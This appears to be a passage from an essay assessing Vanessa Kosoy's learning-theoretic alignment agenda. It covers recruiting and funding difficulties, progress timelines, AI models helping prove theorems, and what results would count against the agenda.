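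Recruiting researchers was hard. The Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER), an Israeli charity with Kosoy on its board, used a grant from the FTX Future Fund's regranting programme to advertise for one researcher with a record of proving original theorems. It then offered $50,000 for the best substantial contribution to the agenda submitted before October 2023, mainly to find people it could hire. An entry had to contain either a new theorem that was difficult to prove or an unexpected new definition with many natural properties, and it had to score at least 12 out of 16 points from a panel of judges. ALTER received only one submission, which did not merit the prize.

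This is weak evidence about whether the problems are solvable, because ALTER promised entrants no guidance, and they had to learn an unfamiliar theory and find a publishable result in it largely by themselves. It does suggest that "shovel-ready", Kosoy's term for the problems, applied mainly to people who already knew the theory.

Money has been limited too. CORAL's annual spending of about $400,000 came from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), MIRI, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a donor lottery. Part of it went directly to Kosoy. Kosoy also applied on the funding platform Manifund for funding for a third researcher, but raised nothing. The group seems to have grown anyway, since the October 2026 paper lists Pathak at CORAL and acknowledges support from ARIA and the grant-maker Coefficient Giving.

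The number of institutions involved makes the effort look larger than it is. Kosoy has positions at CORAL and ALTER and is a doctoral student at the Technion, but she says she does the same research at all three. Some of the later work came from people she supervised for a limited time through MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers. In her review around the turn of 2025, she still considered the number of competent researchers the bottleneck.

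### Whether the theory can arrive in time

In 2023 Kosoy thought progress had been "pretty good" given the hours people had put in, and she saw no obstacle that cast doubt on the whole endeavour. But she thought most of the work still lay ahead, and found it hard to say whether a solution would arrive in time.

Much remained to be done under her own plan, which starts with the theory of agents. The next step is to turn PSI, her alignment proposal, from an informal idea into a toy model whose properties can be proved under unrealistic assumptions. At first, the toy model's calculations may only have to be possible in principle, with limits on memory and time added later. After that comes a semi-realistic model, which people could conceivably implement if they had 100 years and all other work on AI capabilities stopped. Later steps are to make the assumptions more realistic, answer questions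 from other sciences and build the system.

Three and a half years later, PSI is still largely informal and most of the theory of agents is missing. Reaching the last stages by 2028 would require far faster progress.

AI systems might provide some of it. Kosoy and Pathak say their paper grew out of a few months of research that included many brainstorming sessions with GPT-5.6 and later GPT-6. AI models improved the main bound. They also drafted the proofs in the appendix from the researchers' notes, over many rounds of feedback. If this works for other directions, the shortage of mathematicians matters less. But the same systems can help people build more capable AI, which would leave the agenda less time.

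One reviewer of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* would like it combined with scalable oversight and AI control, two approaches to supervising AI systems that people can't fully trust or check. That could make parts of the theory useful before the rest is finished, though the reviewer doesn't explain how the combination would work.

### What a proof signals when AI can find it

Under ALTER's 2022 rules, a difficult proof counted as a sign of a substantial contribution. At the time, a difficult theorem showed that a skilled person thought a framework was worth a great deal of effort, and that the framework had enough structure to support deep results. A difficult theorem proved by an AI system is still evidence of structure, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone thought the question was important. The number of theorems therefore becomes a poorer measure of progress.

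ALTER's other criterion, a good definition, is a more reliable measure of progress for now. In the 2026 paper, GPT-6 Astra improved a regret bound for a problem that people had already defined. A list of problems fixed in advance also becomes more useful, because it distinguishes theorems that someone needed from those that were merely provable. Checking proofs matters more too, since people take much longer to read a long proof than a model takes to draft one.

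### What would count against the agenda

In her 2023 statement and her funding application, Kosoy hasn't named a result that would refute the agenda as a whole. In response to the application's question about the most likely causes of failure, she wrote that CORAL might not find a suitable researcher, that the researcher might lack the necessary skill, or that their chosen research direction might be largely unsuccessful. Any of these could happen without casting much doubt on the agenda.

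When a conjecture fails, Kosoy tends to look for a better version, as she did with the regret bound that the password example ruled out and with the false conjecture about inferring an ideal agent's utility function. Mathematicians often work this way, but it means a single failure rarely counts against the programme. She does allow that some of its aims may be mistaken, such as deriving classical game theory from learning theory.

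A proof that no hypothesis class can be both rich enough for the real world and tractable would seriously undermine the agenda. The hardness results for robust bandits are a small step toward such a proof. But people plan and learn in the real world with limited brains, so Kosoy could reasonably reply that the proof had used the wrong class.

Success with another approach would be harder to dismiss. If a theory of deep learning reliably predicted how trained systems behave in new situations, and developers could use it to check a system's goals, alignment might not need regret bounds for agents. Kosoy already accepts that such a theory could replace part of her work on priors.

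Lack of progress on direction 1 would also count against the agenda, because the other results can't be extended to realistic environments without a suitable language. If, by 2028, with AI systems helping to prove theorems, no one has found a language that supports both efficient learning and efficient planning for interacting objects, the shortage of researchers would no longer be a convincing explanation for the lack of progress. Kosoy has not committed to such a test, and her hopeful farewell in 2023 is the closest she has come to setting a date.
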